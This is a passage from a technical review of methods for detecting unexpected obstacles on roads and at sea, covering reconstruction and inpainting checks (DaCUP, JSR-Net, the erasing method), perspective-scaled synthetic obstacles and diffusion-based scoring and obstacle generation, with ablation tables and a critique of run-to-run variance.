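| Cityscapes | 56.2% | 26.3% | 48.4% | 5.9% |
| Mix of both datasets, as large as Cityscapes | 61.3% | 10.0% | 63.0% | 3.9% |
| All of Cityscapes and BDD100K | 52.2% | 22.9% | 78.5% | 2.7% |

The embedding reduced FPR95 in every case, but it raised AP only with varied roads. It lowered AP by 7.8 points with Cityscapes alone and raised it by 26.3 points with all the images from both datasets.

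### Comparing each location with the rest of the road

No training set contains every road surface. DaCUP therefore also asks how far each location lies from the average road in the same photograph:

d(x, y) = ‖ē − e(x, y)‖

Here ē is the average embedding of all locations that a mask marks as road. Suppose a car turns into a street with red cobblestones, which never appeared in training. The decoder may reproduce them badly, but their embeddings should resemble one another and so lie close to the average. The embeddings of a crate on the cobblestones should lie farther from the average.

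The mask will sometimes include the crate by mistake. If the road is uniform and the crate makes up a share q of the masked locations, the average moves towards the crate and the distance between them is multiplied by 1 − q. This error would normally do little harm, because most obstacles cover only a tiny part of the road. A street with two surfaces could be harder, because the average may fall between the two clusters and far from both.

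DaCUP computes this distance twice, once with a mask from the predicted labels and once with a mask from the places where the reconstruction error is low. If one mask is poor, the other may still be usable.

Vojíř and Matas added the parts of DaCUP to JSR-Net one at a time, training each version on the smaller mix of Cityscapes and BDD100K.

| Version | Four sets, AP | Four sets, FPR95 | Obstacle Track+, AP | Obstacle Track+, FPR95 |
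|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | 85.4% | 4.5% | 61.3% | 10.0% |
| With the embedding | 87.6% | 3.3% | 63.0% | 3.9% |
| With the distances as well | 90.9% | 2.4% | 80.5% | 2.7% |
| With inpainting as well (full DaCUP) | 91.2% | 2.4% | 86.1% | 1.5% |

The distances raised AP on Obstacle Track+ by 17.5 points, far more than the standard deviation of 2.5 points between training runs. In the separate results that Vojíř and Matas list for the two halves, most of the gain came from the set based on RoadObstacle21, where AP rose from 36.4% to 68.8%. AP on the 105 older images rose only from 89.6% to 92.2%, as there was less room for improvement.

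### Small obstacles and familiar cargo

DaCUP's main weakness is small, distant obstacles. Vojíř and Matas suspect that the cause is the low resolution of the embeddings, which DaCUP enlarges without adding finer detail from earlier layers. Each embedding covers a cell of 16 by 16 pixels. During training, a majority vote decides whether a cell counts as road, so an obstacle that fills less than half of a cell gets the label "road" at this stage. With the Cityscapes camera described earlier, a crate 30 centimetres wide is narrower than one cell beyond about 42 metres.

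DaCUP trains without real unknown obstacles, but according to their code documentation, Vojíř and Matas used some for validation, in the Lost and Found training images. These images include most of the lost cargo that appears in the test set. If they used the validation scores to choose which version to keep, the results on that test set may be slightly too favourable.

In May 2024 they released a version that takes its features from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled photographs. AP rose from 89.7% to 93.3% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found and from 81.5% to 83.6% on RoadObstacle21, but fell from 94.3% to 90.7% on the 105 daylight images.

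### Inpainting only where there is an alarm

The erasing method fills in the whole road and then looks for differences. DaCUP looks for suspicious places first and uses inpainting to check them:

1. Mark the pixels where the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, which the network learns.
2. Enlarge the marked regions slightly, using a square of 7 by 7 pixels.
3. Erase these regions and fill them from their surroundings, using the same gated-convolution program as the erasing method.
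4. Measure the perceptual difference between the photograph and the filled-in image, using VGG features from three layers.
5. Combine this difference with the logits, the reconstruction error and the two distances to produce the final anomaly score.

Suppose a shadow across part of a lane marking raises an alarm. The marking continues on both sides of the erased area, so the inpainting program can redraw the missing piece. The result differs little from the original image, and the score falls. Nothing around a single crate indicates that a crate should be there, so the program paints asphalt in its place. The difference is then large, and the alarm remains.

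Vojíř and Matas chose a fixed comparison over a trained discrepancy network to avoid relying on synthetic obstacles, which they consider poor in quality and variety. The comparison still involves a little training. DaCUP learns how much weight to give each VGG layer, and it also trains on random holes elsewhere in the image to learn what imperfect filling looks like on harmless surfaces.

Because the hole follows the alarm's outline, its size can match the obstacle. But the check works only if the alarm covers the whole object. If the reconstruction error marks just half of a crate, the program may paint that half back in, as it can in the erasing method. The inpainted image would then differ little from the original, and the check could suppress a correct alarm. Enlarging the region with a 7 by 7 square adds only about three pixels on each side, which helps with a ragged outline but not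 with half a crate. The check examines only regions that raised an alarm, so it cannot find a crate that the reconstruction error missed entirely.

### Adding the check to other detectors

The check needs only an anomaly score for each pixel, so Vojíř and Matas also attached a simpler version to other detectors without retraining them. It erases the regions where a detector's score is above a threshold, fills them in, and replaces the score there with the average of the original score and the perceptual difference. For each detector, they tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best, which may somewhat inflate the results.

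Three of the detectors have not been described yet. ODIN slightly alters the input image before computing the softmax probabilities, because this affects known objects more than unknown ones. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a pixel's features lie from the typical features of the nearest known class. Maximized Entropy uses outlier exposure, training a segmentation network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for objects from another photo collection. The scores below are for Obstacle Track+.

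| Detector | AP before | AP after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 11.8% | 41.3% | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| ODIN | 20.4% | 53.4% | 18.7% | 7.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 31.6% | 45.8% | 17.9% | 9.2% |
| Image Resynthesis (2019) | 54.9% | 57.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| JSR-Net | 56.2% | 65.7% | 26.3% | 22.0% |
| SynBoost | 68.4% | 75.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Maximized Entropy | 86.4% | 86.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

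The weakest detectors gained the most AP, presumably because they had the most false alarms to remove. Maximized Entropy gained no AP, but its FPR95 fell by nearly half. ODIN improved greatly, but it still wrongly flags about one road pixel in fourteen at 95% recall.

The averaging step may explain why Image Resynthesis kept the same FPR95. The average of two non-negative numbers is at least half of either one, so the check cannot lower a score by more than half. If a few obstacle pixels have low scores, the threshold for 95% recall must also be low, and false alarms can stay above it even after the check halves their scores. SynBoost's FPR95 on Road Anomaly similarly stayed at about 52%.

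DaCUP itself gained little from this simpler version, which raised its AP from 80.5% to 80.9% and cut its FPR95 from 2.7% to 1.6%. Training the check together with the rest of the detector raised AP to 86.1%, which suggests that the detector has to learn how much to rely on the filled-in image.

### The same check at sea

Vojíř and Matas also tested DaCUP for use on boats, where the task is to find anything that is neither water nor sky. They retrained the segmentation network and the other parts of the detector on maritime images, but left the inpainting program unchanged. They tested it on MODS, a benchmark for obstacle detection by unmanned boats, which also includes results for a danger zone within 15 metres of the vessel.

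| Version | F1, all obstacles | Precision, danger zone | Recall, danger zone | F1, danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaCUP without inpainting | 88.4 | 80.0% | 92.9% | 86.0 |
| DaCUP with inpainting | 88.2 | 64.7% | 85.5% | 73.6 |

The check made almost no difference over all obstacles, but it made detection worse in the danger zone close to the boat. Based on these figures, for every 100 real obstacles in that zone, correct detections fell from about 93 to 86, while false ones rose from about 23 to 47.

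Vojíř and Matas attribute the false detections to the inpainting program, which had not been trained on maritime images and filled the water with things that were not there. DaCUP treats differences between the inpainted patch and the photograph as evidence of an obstacle, so a check intended to remove false alarms can create them when the inpainting is poor. A road under snow or standing water might cause the same problem.

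Without inpainting, DaCUP's F1 in the danger zone was only two points below that of the best specialised method, WaSR, which scored 88.0. WaSR is a network designed to detect obstacles on water, and it uses extra information such as measurements of the boat's motion.

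## How much the rebuilt image adds to a detector trained on synthetic obstacles

JSR-Net, DaCUP and the erasing method all rebuild the road, but they also train on synthetic obstacles, which are known objects or shapes pasted onto the road. A network trained on thousands of these might find a real crate from the photograph alone. The most direct way to check is to retrain the network without the rebuilt image, on the same synthetic obstacles, and compare the scores.

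### Objects and polygons pasted onto the road

For the erasing method, Lis and colleagues made all their practice obstacles from Cityscapes, as follows:

1. Cut out people and vehicles along their hand-drawn outlines. Traffic lights and signs have no individual outlines, so treat each connected patch of light or sign pixels in the label map as one object.
2. Keep objects that measure 10 to 150 pixels and cover 100 to 5,000 pixels. The small sizes imitate distant obstacles.
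3. Paste randomly chosen objects onto the drivable area of Cityscapes photographs.
4. Erase and fill in the road with the usual sliding window.
5. Train the discrepancy network to separate the pasted objects from the road. Pixels outside the road do not count.

The synthetic obstacles can look absurd, such as a pedestrian 60 pixels tall standing just in front of the car, but this matters little if the network only has to learn that something on the road is not road.

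JSR-Net's synthetic obstacles are random polygons rather than objects. Vojir and colleagues scatter random points inside a box with sides of 32 to 256 pixels and draw the smallest convex polygon that contains them. They fill it with a piece of the same photograph from outside the road, or with a random colour and some noise, and place up to ten polygons on the road. One purpose is to stop the network from learning to label the lower part of an image "road" whatever it contains. It could otherwise do well in training that way, because the lower part of a driving image nearly always shows road.

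Without the polygons, JSR-Net's average AP fell from 82.9% to 60.9% and its FPR95 rose from 5.1% to 11.5%. Removing the loss that makes the decoder reconstruct only road lowered AP by 3.8 points, so the polygons contributed nearly six times as much to AP as that loss did.

Removing the reconstruction loss from JSR-Net does not show how much reconstruction as a whole contributes, because that version kept the decoder and still compared its output with the photograph. The score for the segmentation output alone does not show this either, because that network was never trained on polygons. A version of JSR-Net trained on polygons without the reconstructed image would have measured the contribution for that detector.

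### The erasing method without the erasing

Lis and colleagues did run this test on the revised erasing method. They fed the discrepancy network two copies of the photograph, one in place of the filled-in image, and retrained it. If the copies are identical, the correlation between them reduces to

c(p) = Σ_d f_d(p)²

which measures how strong the features are at a location and nothing else. The network becomes an ordinary obstacle detector that works from one image.

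They also tried two substitutes for inpainting that were cruder or needed less computation: a Gaussian blur with a kernel of 200 pixels, the width of a hole, and an image redrawn from the predicted labels. Two other versions left out the discrepancy network. One subtracted the colours of the filled-in image from those of the photograph, and the other flagged every gap that the segmentation network left inside the road.

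| Version | Lost and Found NoKnown, AP | Lost and Found NoKnown, F1 | 30 practice images, AP | 30 practice images, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.3% | 54.0 | 91.0% | 60.0 |
| Two copies of the photograph | 81.9% | 54.6 | 89.9% | 54.7 |
| Blur instead of inpainting | 78.5% | 50.3 | 89.3% | 55.3 |
| Redrawing instead of inpainting | 65.0% | 35.6 | 83.7% | 45.2 |
| Inpainting with plain colour difference | 19.6% | 7.8 | 13.1% | 11.1 |
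| Gaps in the predicted road | 36.5% | 23.1 | 28.3% | 26.1 |

The practice images are the public ones for RoadObstacle21, and F1 is the component-level score.

On Lost and Found, the version with two copies, which does not use inpainting, scored only 0.4 points lower in AP than the full method and 0.6 points higher in F1. On the practice images, it scored lower on both measures, by 1.1 points of AP and 5.3 points of F1. Lis and colleagues conclude that this version confirms the importance of inpainting, but the Lost and Found results do not support that conclusion.

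Of the component scores behind that F1 difference on the practice images, the average PPV of the flagged patches rose from 46.9 to 57.0 with inpainting, while the average sIoU of the obstacles fell from 62.2 to 59.4. The detector covered the obstacles at least as well without inpainting, but more of what it flagged was not obstacle. Inpainting may therefore help mainly by letting the detector reject harmless texture.

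FPR95 doesn't show how much the rebuilt image helps, because it was 100% on the practice images for every version that used the discrepancy network, and on Lost and Found it depends mostly on how much of each obstacle the road mask leaves out.

Removing the discrepancy network hurt detection far more than removing the filled-in image. Without the network, comparing the original and filled-in images by colour alone scored below even the crude method of flagging gaps in the predicted road. The trained network did almost as well without the filled-in image as with it, at least on Lost and Found.

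A bad second image also gave worse results than none, as AP on Lost and Found was 16.9 points lower with redrawn images than with two copies of the photograph. The network could in principle learn to ignore the second image, but its training does little to encourage this. The generator and the discrepancy network both learned from Cityscapes, so redrawn roads probably match the photographs much better in training than on other streets.

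### A somewhat larger gain in the original version

The original erasing method extracted features with an older network, VGG. Lis and colleagues also removed the method's parts one at a time, including the noise they added to the training images to imitate rough asphalt. All values are AP.

| Part removed | 105 daylight images | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, test |
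|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| Inpainting (two copies of the photograph) | 81.9% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Noise in the training images | 77.7% | 86.8% | 85.0% |
| Blur of the photograph | 80.5% | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Discrepancy network | 15.3% | 21.1% | 23.1% |

Here inpainting added 2.2 to 2.8 points on every set. On the daylight images, which have rougher roads, the noise added 7.0 points and the slight blur 4.2, both more than inpainting. On the smoother Fishyscapes roads, only inpainting helped.

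It is unclear why the gain shrank in the revised version. The stronger feature network may be one reason. The inpainting program computes the filled-in image from the photograph, so the image adds no new evidence about the scene. It adds information built into the program about how surfaces usually continue, and a better feature network may already supply part of that. This explanation is only a guess, because the two versions also differ in their test images.

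### Could chance explain the differences?

Training the same network twice gives two slightly different detectors, because the starting weights and the order of the images vary. Lis and colleagues report one score for each version of the erasing method and no measure of this variation. Repeated runs of similar detectors give a rough estimate of it.

Vojíř and Matas trained DaCUP four times without its inpainting check. The standard deviation of AP was 2.5 points on Obstacle Track+ as a whole. In their separate results for single datasets, it ranged from 0.5 points on Road Anomaly to 3.9 on the set based on RoadObstacle21. Lis and colleagues reported the spread over three runs for their 2022 detector, which uses the same frozen features as the revised erasing method. They included the same 30 practice images.

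If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 · s. The table compares each gain from inpainting with that figure, using the s of whichever detector was tested on the most similar images.

| Gain from inpainting | Size of gain | Borrowed s | √2 · s | Gain divided by √2 · s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP on Lost and Found, revised version | 0.4 | 0.6 (DaCUP) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
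| AP on the practice images, revised version | 1.1 | 0.7 (2022 detector) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| F1 on the practice images, revised version | 5.3 | 3.0 (2022 detector) | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| AP on the daylight images, original version | 2.8 | 1.3 (DaCUP) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| AP on Fishyscapes, original version | 2.2 | 1.1 (DaCUP) | 1.6 | 1.4 |

None of the gains reaches twice the expected variation, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. The borrowed figures for this variation are rough, since each comes from three or four runs of a different detector, and they may be too low. One version of the 2022 detector, which uses random pasting and takes a single image as input, closely resembles the erasing method without inpainting. Its AP on Lost and Found had a standard deviation of 10.2 points.

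The gains in the original version presumably come from the same two trained networks scored on different images. A lucky training run would raise all of them together, so their consistent direction may make them look more convincing than they are.

The practice set is also small, with only 45 obstacles in 30 images, so a few errors can change the score noticeably. A detector that found 27 of the obstacles and raised 18 false alarms would have an F1 of 60. Missing three more obstacles would lower F1 to 55, as would raising about nine more false alarms.

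A large benefit from inpainting is unlikely, since none of the five AP comparisons shows a gain above 2.8 points. These comparisons cannot distinguish a true benefit of a few points from none. Training each version several times and scoring every run on the full RoadObstacle21 test set would be a much better test.

A later comparison in DaCUP shows larger differences. The table gives AP without the inpainting check, averaged over four runs, and AP with a check trained together with the rest of the detector, from only one run.

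| Test images | Without inpainting | With inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 86.0 ± 0.6% | 84.5% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 90.6 ± 1.1% | 89.7% |
| Road Anomaly | 94.9 ± 0.5% | 96.2% |
| 105 daylight images | 92.2 ± 1.3% | 94.3% |
| Set based on RoadObstacle21 | 68.8 ± 3.9% | 77.9% |

The gain of 9.1 points on the last set and the loss of 1.5 points on Lost and Found are both more than twice the spread. Like the revised erasing method, DaCUP seems to benefit from inpainting on varied surfaces but not on roads that resemble its training images. This pattern does not always hold, since AP on Lost and Found rose from 78.0% to 83.2% when Vojíř and Matas added the simpler check to JSR-Net, although that result uses the best of the several thresholds they tried.

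### Labels without the redrawn image

Redrawing the whole scene made a clearer difference in the 2019 detector. Lis and colleagues trained one version of the detector's discrepancy network without the redrawn image ("labels only") and another without the labels ("resynthesis only"). The values are AUROC with PSP Net as the segmentation network.

| Inputs besides the photograph | Lost and Found, whole image | Lost and Found, road only | Road Anomaly |
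|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and redrawn image | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Labels only | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Redrawn image only | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

On the road, adding the redrawn image to the labels raised AUROC by 0.10, meaning the chance that the detector scores a random road pixel higher than a random obstacle pixel fell from 17% to 7%. With Bayesian SegNet, the gain was also 0.10 on the road, but 0.01 on Road Anomaly.

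The generator redraws the image from the labels alone, so, as with inpainting, the result adds no new evidence about the scene. It does add what the generator has learned about how each class looks. The labels-only network has to learn this from scratch by training on objects with swapped labels.

Those training examples suit the task poorly because, as Lis and colleagues point out in their 2022 study, many of the objects are above or away from the road, which limits what a detector can learn about small obstacles on it. The redrawn image may have compensated for this. A second image would then help the erasing method less, since that method trains directly on objects pasted onto the road. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies use different measures.

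### Pasted objects that shrink with distance

In *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, Lis and colleagues no longer rebuild the image. They feed a single network the photograph and a perspective map, which gives the width in pixels of a one-metre object at each point on the road. They also use the map to set the size of the objects they paste into the training images.

The map follows from the position of the camera. Let f be the focal length in pixels, H the height of the camera above the road, θ its pitch angle and v the height of a pixel above the centre of the image. On a flat road, the distance to the point at that pixel is

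z = (H / cos θ) · f / (f tan θ − v)

An object one metre wide spans f/z pixels, so the value of the map is

P = f / z = (cos θ / H) · (f tan θ − v)

The term in the last bracket is the number of pixels between the point and the horizon. For a level camera 1.5 metres above the road, the scale is 100 pixels per metre at a point 150 pixels below the horizon and 20 pixels per metre at a point 30 pixels below it.

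The training program places obstacles as follows:

1. Lay a grid on the road, with lines 3.5 metres apart along the road and 1 metre apart across it.
2. Shift each crossing point by a small random amount and pick some of the points.
3. At each chosen point, multiply P by 0.25 and 0.55 metres to get the smallest and largest permitted size in pixels.
4. Paste a Cityscapes cut-out whose size falls in that range. The size is the average of its width, its height and the square root of its area.

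The program never resizes a cut-out, which avoids scaling artefacts. Where the image scale is 100 pixels per metre, it chooses a cut-out between 25 and 55 pixels in size. A car photographed from about 100 metres away, and therefore only 40 pixels wide, can become an obstacle 40 centimetres wide at a distance of 23 metres.

Lis and colleagues compared this placement with the random pasting used in the erasing method, with and without the map as an input. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

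| Pasting | Perspective map as input | RoadObstacle21, F1 | RoadObstacle21, AP | Lost and Found NoKnown, F1 | Lost and Found NoKnown, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 43.7 ± 6.6 | 73.3 ± 1.7% | 48.5 ± 6.4 | 74.5 ± 10.2% |
| Scaled | no | 52.5 ± 6.7 | 70.6 ± 1.0% | 63.5 ± 3.9 | 86.0 ± 0.8% |
| Random | yes | 56.1 ± 1.7 | 77.1 ± 0.9% | 52.4 ± 2.6 | 82.1 ± 3.3% |
| Scaled | yes | 67.1 ± 1.7 | 75.2 ± 0.1% | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 87.4 ± 0.4% |

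Together, the two changes raised F1 by 23.4 points on RoadObstacle21 and by 20.1 on Lost and Found, far more than the spread between runs. Most of the improvement on RoadObstacle21 came from fewer false alarms near the car, along with slightly more correct detections.

On RoadObstacle21, however, scaled pasting lowered AP by about two points. Lis and colleagues observed that networks trained with random pasting often fill in large objects more completely, but miss small ones and produce small false alarms. Filling in large objects raises AP because they contain most of the obstacle pixels.

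Objects of 0.1 to 0.3 metres gave the highest F1 on the Lost and Found training images, and objects of 0.5 to 0.9 metres did so on the RoadObstacle21 practice images, so Lis and colleagues chose a size range in between. They also argue that mixing all sizes works less well, but the scores they list for that option are identical to those in the third row above. Those scores come from the test sets and are little guide to results on the training and practice images.

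The 2022 detector outscored the revised erasing method on both test sets. With a predicted road mask, the erasing method had an F1 of 50.8 on RoadObstacle21 and 54.0 on Lost and Found. Even with the hand-labelled road, it reached 51.1 and 61.1, compared with 67.1 and 68.6 for the 2022 detector. Better synthetic training obstacles and a map of scale therefore achieved more than the filled-in image did in any test of the erasing method.

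The map requires a calibrated camera and a fairly flat road, although a rough estimate was enough on RoadObstacle21, which has no calibration data. Lis and colleagues did not test whether adding a filled-in image would improve this detector further. DaCUP's results suggest that any gain would be most likely on rough or unfamiliar surfaces.

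## Diffusion models for rebuilding images, scoring pixels and making practice obstacles

The erasing method and DaCUP both fill in the road with an inpainting program from 2018. Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in small steps. Researchers have rarely used them to rebuild road scenes for obstacle detection, and more often use them to generate obstacles for training detectors.

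### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to generate images as follows:

1. Mix a training image x₀ with random Gaussian noise ε. At noise level t, the result is

   x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

   where ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest.

2. Train a network to predict ε from the noisy image and the noise level, by minimising the squared error of the prediction.

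3. To generate a new image, start with pure noise and use the network to remove a little of it at a time.

A model trained only on normal scenes should generate only normal scenes. To rebuild a particular photograph, a detector usually adds noise up to an intermediate level and then removes it. The noise has to hide the obstacle but leave enough of the street visible to guide the reconstruction. *AnomalySD* (2024), which was not designed for roads, starts from a partly noised image because images generated from pure noise can differ greatly from the original.

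In *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Moradi, Grasso and colleagues (2025) argue that no single noise level can both erase anomalies and keep fine normal detail. A simple calculation shows why. If a patch of n pixels has contrast d with its surroundings, its average stands out from the noise by d · √(n · ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)) standard deviations. The table gives this value for three invented objects with d = 0.2.

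| Object | ᾱ = 0.9 | ᾱ = 0.5 | ᾱ = 0.1 | ᾱ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble, 3 by 3 pixels | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Crate, 30 by 30 pixels | 18 | 6 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Box close to the car, 150 by 150 pixels | 90 | 30 | 10 | 4.3 |

At ᾱ = 0.5, the noise hides the pebble, but the crate is still obvious. At ᾱ = 0.02, the noise also hides the crate and the texture of the asphalt, so the model has to generate a new surface, but the large box is still visible. These values are only a rough guide, because the model may still remove an object that shows through the noise, since nothing like it appeared in training.

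### Rebuilding scenes off the road

In 2024, *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* described street images as too large for a diffusion model to process directly. The reconstruction methods that Yan and Elger listed for road scenes in 2026 were still the 2019 resynthesis method, SynBoost and JSR-Net, none of which uses diffusion. The closest published work is in off-road robotics, where Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model in *Anomalies-by-Synthesis* to remove vehicles, people and buildings from images of natural terrain.

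Their method starts from pure noise and steers the model towards the photograph. It aims to draw an edited image x with a probability proportional to

q(x) · exp(−λ ‖x − x_input‖²)

Here q(x) is high for images that resemble the training data, and the second factor is high for images close to the photograph. The constant λ creates a trade-off similar to that of the noise level, since a high value tends to preserve the obstacle and a low one lets the ground change. At each step, the model estimates the finished image, and the method adjusts the noisy image to bring this estimate closer to the photograph.

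The diffusion model also slightly alters pixels all over the image, so simply subtracting one image from the other fails, as it does in the erasing method. Jiang and colleagues instead compare features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and average the differences within segments outlined by another pretrained network, Segment Anything. They tested the method on two off-road datasets, RUGD and RELLIS-3D, and reported average precision (AP).

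| Method | RUGD | RELLIS-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.9% | 56.8% |
| Without sharpening the CLIP features | 72.4% | 47.5% |
| Comparing colours instead of features | 30.2% | 14.4% |
| Nearest stored features, no rebuilt image | 70.5% | 53.6% |

The method in the last row compares each location's features with 50,000 stored examples from the training images. The full method beat it by only 0.4 points on RUGD and 3.2 on RELLIS-3D, which is a small improvement given that it has to generate a whole image. Jiang and colleagues report that their method outperforms every alternative on both datasets, in AP and in an F1 score that limits the influence of large objects. However, this is true only if we take the better of their two versions for each result.

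Editing takes about 18 seconds per image, or 1.8 seconds with faster sampling that slightly reduces accuracy. The resolution is also low for road use, since the feature network turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14. In a Cityscapes frame shrunk to a width of 224 pixels, a 30-centimetre crate 20 metres away would be less than four pixels wide.

A diffusion inpainter could also replace the 2018 program in the erasing method. However, *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* found that LaMa, a lighter non-diffusion inpainter, was more efficient and more stable than Stable Diffusion on driving images.

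### Scoring without a rebuilt image

A diffusion model can also score an input without rebuilding it. The noise that the network predicts, ε_θ, gives an estimate of the direction in which the data become more probable:

∇ log p(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The predicted noise should match the added noise for familiar data and be less accurate for unfamiliar data. In *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish scores based on this prediction error from those based on the probability of the data, which is difficult to compute for data with as many dimensions as an image.

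DOoD, the detector presented in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, applies this idea to the features of a segmentation network instead of to pixels:

1. Run a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and take one list of features for each small square of the image.
2. Add known noise ε to each list.
3. Have a small diffusion network predict the noise.
4. Compare the directions of the predicted and actual noise.
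5. Repeat this at 25 low noise levels, add up the results with more weight on the higher levels, and average the total with the segmentation network's own uncertainty.

The score at one noise level is

e_t = −(ε_θ · ε) / (‖ε_θ‖ ‖ε‖)

It is −1 when the two directions agree and rises as they diverge.

The diffusion network processes each list of features separately, without using the neighbouring lists. When the developers used a standard image network, which does use them, it often gave high scores at the edge of an unknown object but low scores inside, apparently because it could predict each part of the object from the parts around it. Inpainting programs have the same weakness when part of a crate remains visible. Processing the lists separately raised AP on Road Anomaly from 67.3% to 84.7%.

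The developers also compared their score with the error after fully removing the noise and with the squared error of the predicted noise. All three scores used the same kind of features, so "reconstruction" here means rebuilding features, not a picture. The values are AP.

| Score | Road Anomaly, lowest noise level | Road Anomaly, best level | Fishyscapes Static, lowest noise level | Fishyscapes Static, best level |
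|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 52.5% | 84.6% | 58.7% | 71.1% |
| Squared error of predicted noise | 78.9% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Direction of predicted noise | 86.7% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 76.5% |

At its best noise level, reconstruction was only 2.1 points behind the directional score on Road Anomaly, but finding that level requires labelled test images. The directional score did best at the lowest noise level, so it doesn't need labelled images to choose one. It also needs one pass through the network per noise level, and these passes can run in parallel, whereas reconstruction must remove noise one step at a time.

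DOoD does well on large objects and less well on small ones. With one segmentation network, it reached an AP of 89.1% on Road Anomaly and 90.8% on RoadAnomaly21, with an FPR95 below 9% on both. With another, its AP was 79.5% on Lost and Found NoKnown and 64.3% on RoadObstacle21. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, where alarms away from the road also count, FPR95 was about 28% with one network and 30% with the other. The developers attribute the weaker results on small objects to the coarse feature grid, which probably also limits DaCUP on distant obstacles.

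Using fewer noise levels makes DOoD faster. With five levels instead of 25, AP on Road Anomaly fell only from 89.1% to 86.1%, and its running time was comparable to that of earlier detectors.

Moradi and colleagues use only one noise level. Their method, RADAR, adds a very small amount of noise to the image and looks for places where the predicted noise no longer resembles Gaussian noise. They argue that reconstructing the image is slow, sometimes taking 500 steps, and may produce a different normal pattern from the one in the photograph. RADAR's F1 score was 13% higher than the next best method's on 3D-printed material and 7% higher on MVTec-AD, a collection of industrial images. They did not test it on roads, where lighting and surfaces vary much more than on a production line.

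### Painting obstacles into road images

A program that can paint a convincing crate can also supply a detector with practice obstacles. Cut-outs pasted onto a road often have the wrong size or lighting, whereas a diffusion inpainter can adapt an object to its surroundings. de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, built a system named POC for this purpose. It works as follows:

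1. Use a segmentation program that accepts text to find "the road", and choose a random region within it.
2. Crop a square around the region and have Stable Diffusion fill it from a prompt such as "A good photo of carton box".
3. Run the segmentation program on the new patch to outline the object. If it finds none, discard the image.
4. Blend the object into the original photograph with a softened outline, which restores the surrounding road but can keep a shadow next to the object.

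This is a form of outlier exposure, like pasting objects from another dataset. De Jorge and colleagues used it to train three detectors that don't rebuild images: Mask2Anomaly, RPL and RbA. For each detector, they compared objects cut from COCO, a large photo collection, with painted objects of the same types. The values are AP.

| Detector | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, pasted | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, painted | RoadObstacle21, pasted | RoadObstacle21, painted | RoadAnomaly21, pasted | RoadAnomaly21, painted |
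|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 64.5% | 73.0% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| RPL | 58.4% | 69.2% | 94.3% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| RbA | 70.9% | 78.9% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 91.1% | 89.4% |

On Lost and Found, painting objects raised AP by 8 to 11 points and lowered FPR95 for all three detectors, in RbA's case from 8.7% to 3.3%. The obstacles in these test images are real, so the detectors must have learned more than how to recognise Stable Diffusion's output. The improvement did not depend on one set of objects, since painting 25 other types that are more likely to turn up on a street also raised AP on Lost and Found for every detector, by 4 to 16 points.

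On RoadAnomaly21, painting lowered AP for all three detectors. de Jorge and colleagues suggest that its scenes differ too much from Cityscapes for realistic objects to help. The benchmark scores are also weaker evidence than those on Lost and Found, because they probably come from the small sets of public practice images. RPL, for example, has an AP of 94.3% on RoadObstacle21 in this comparison but 85.9% on the private test set in the DOoD study.

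Later systems add more variety, but it is harder to tell what produces their gains. In *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) generate objects separately, cut them out and adjust their position, size and lighting to match the road image. They report average improvements of about 5% in AP and 10% in FPR95 over existing detectors. However, they also changed how the detectors learn, so the generated objects account for only part of the improvement.

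*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates the street as well as the obstacle. One diffusion model redraws a scene from its label map in weather such as fog or snow. Another network then sets an object's position and its size at that distance, and a diffusion inpainter paints it. This produced 10,230 training images with 93 types of object. The next table shows AP for four detectors before and after training on these images. UNO, the only one not yet described, adds a class for unknown objects.

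| Detector | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, before | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, after | RoadObstacle21, before | RoadObstacle21, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 78.3% | 81.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| RPL | 70.6% | 75.9% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 69.5% | 74.2% | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| UNO | 74.5% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 84.4% |

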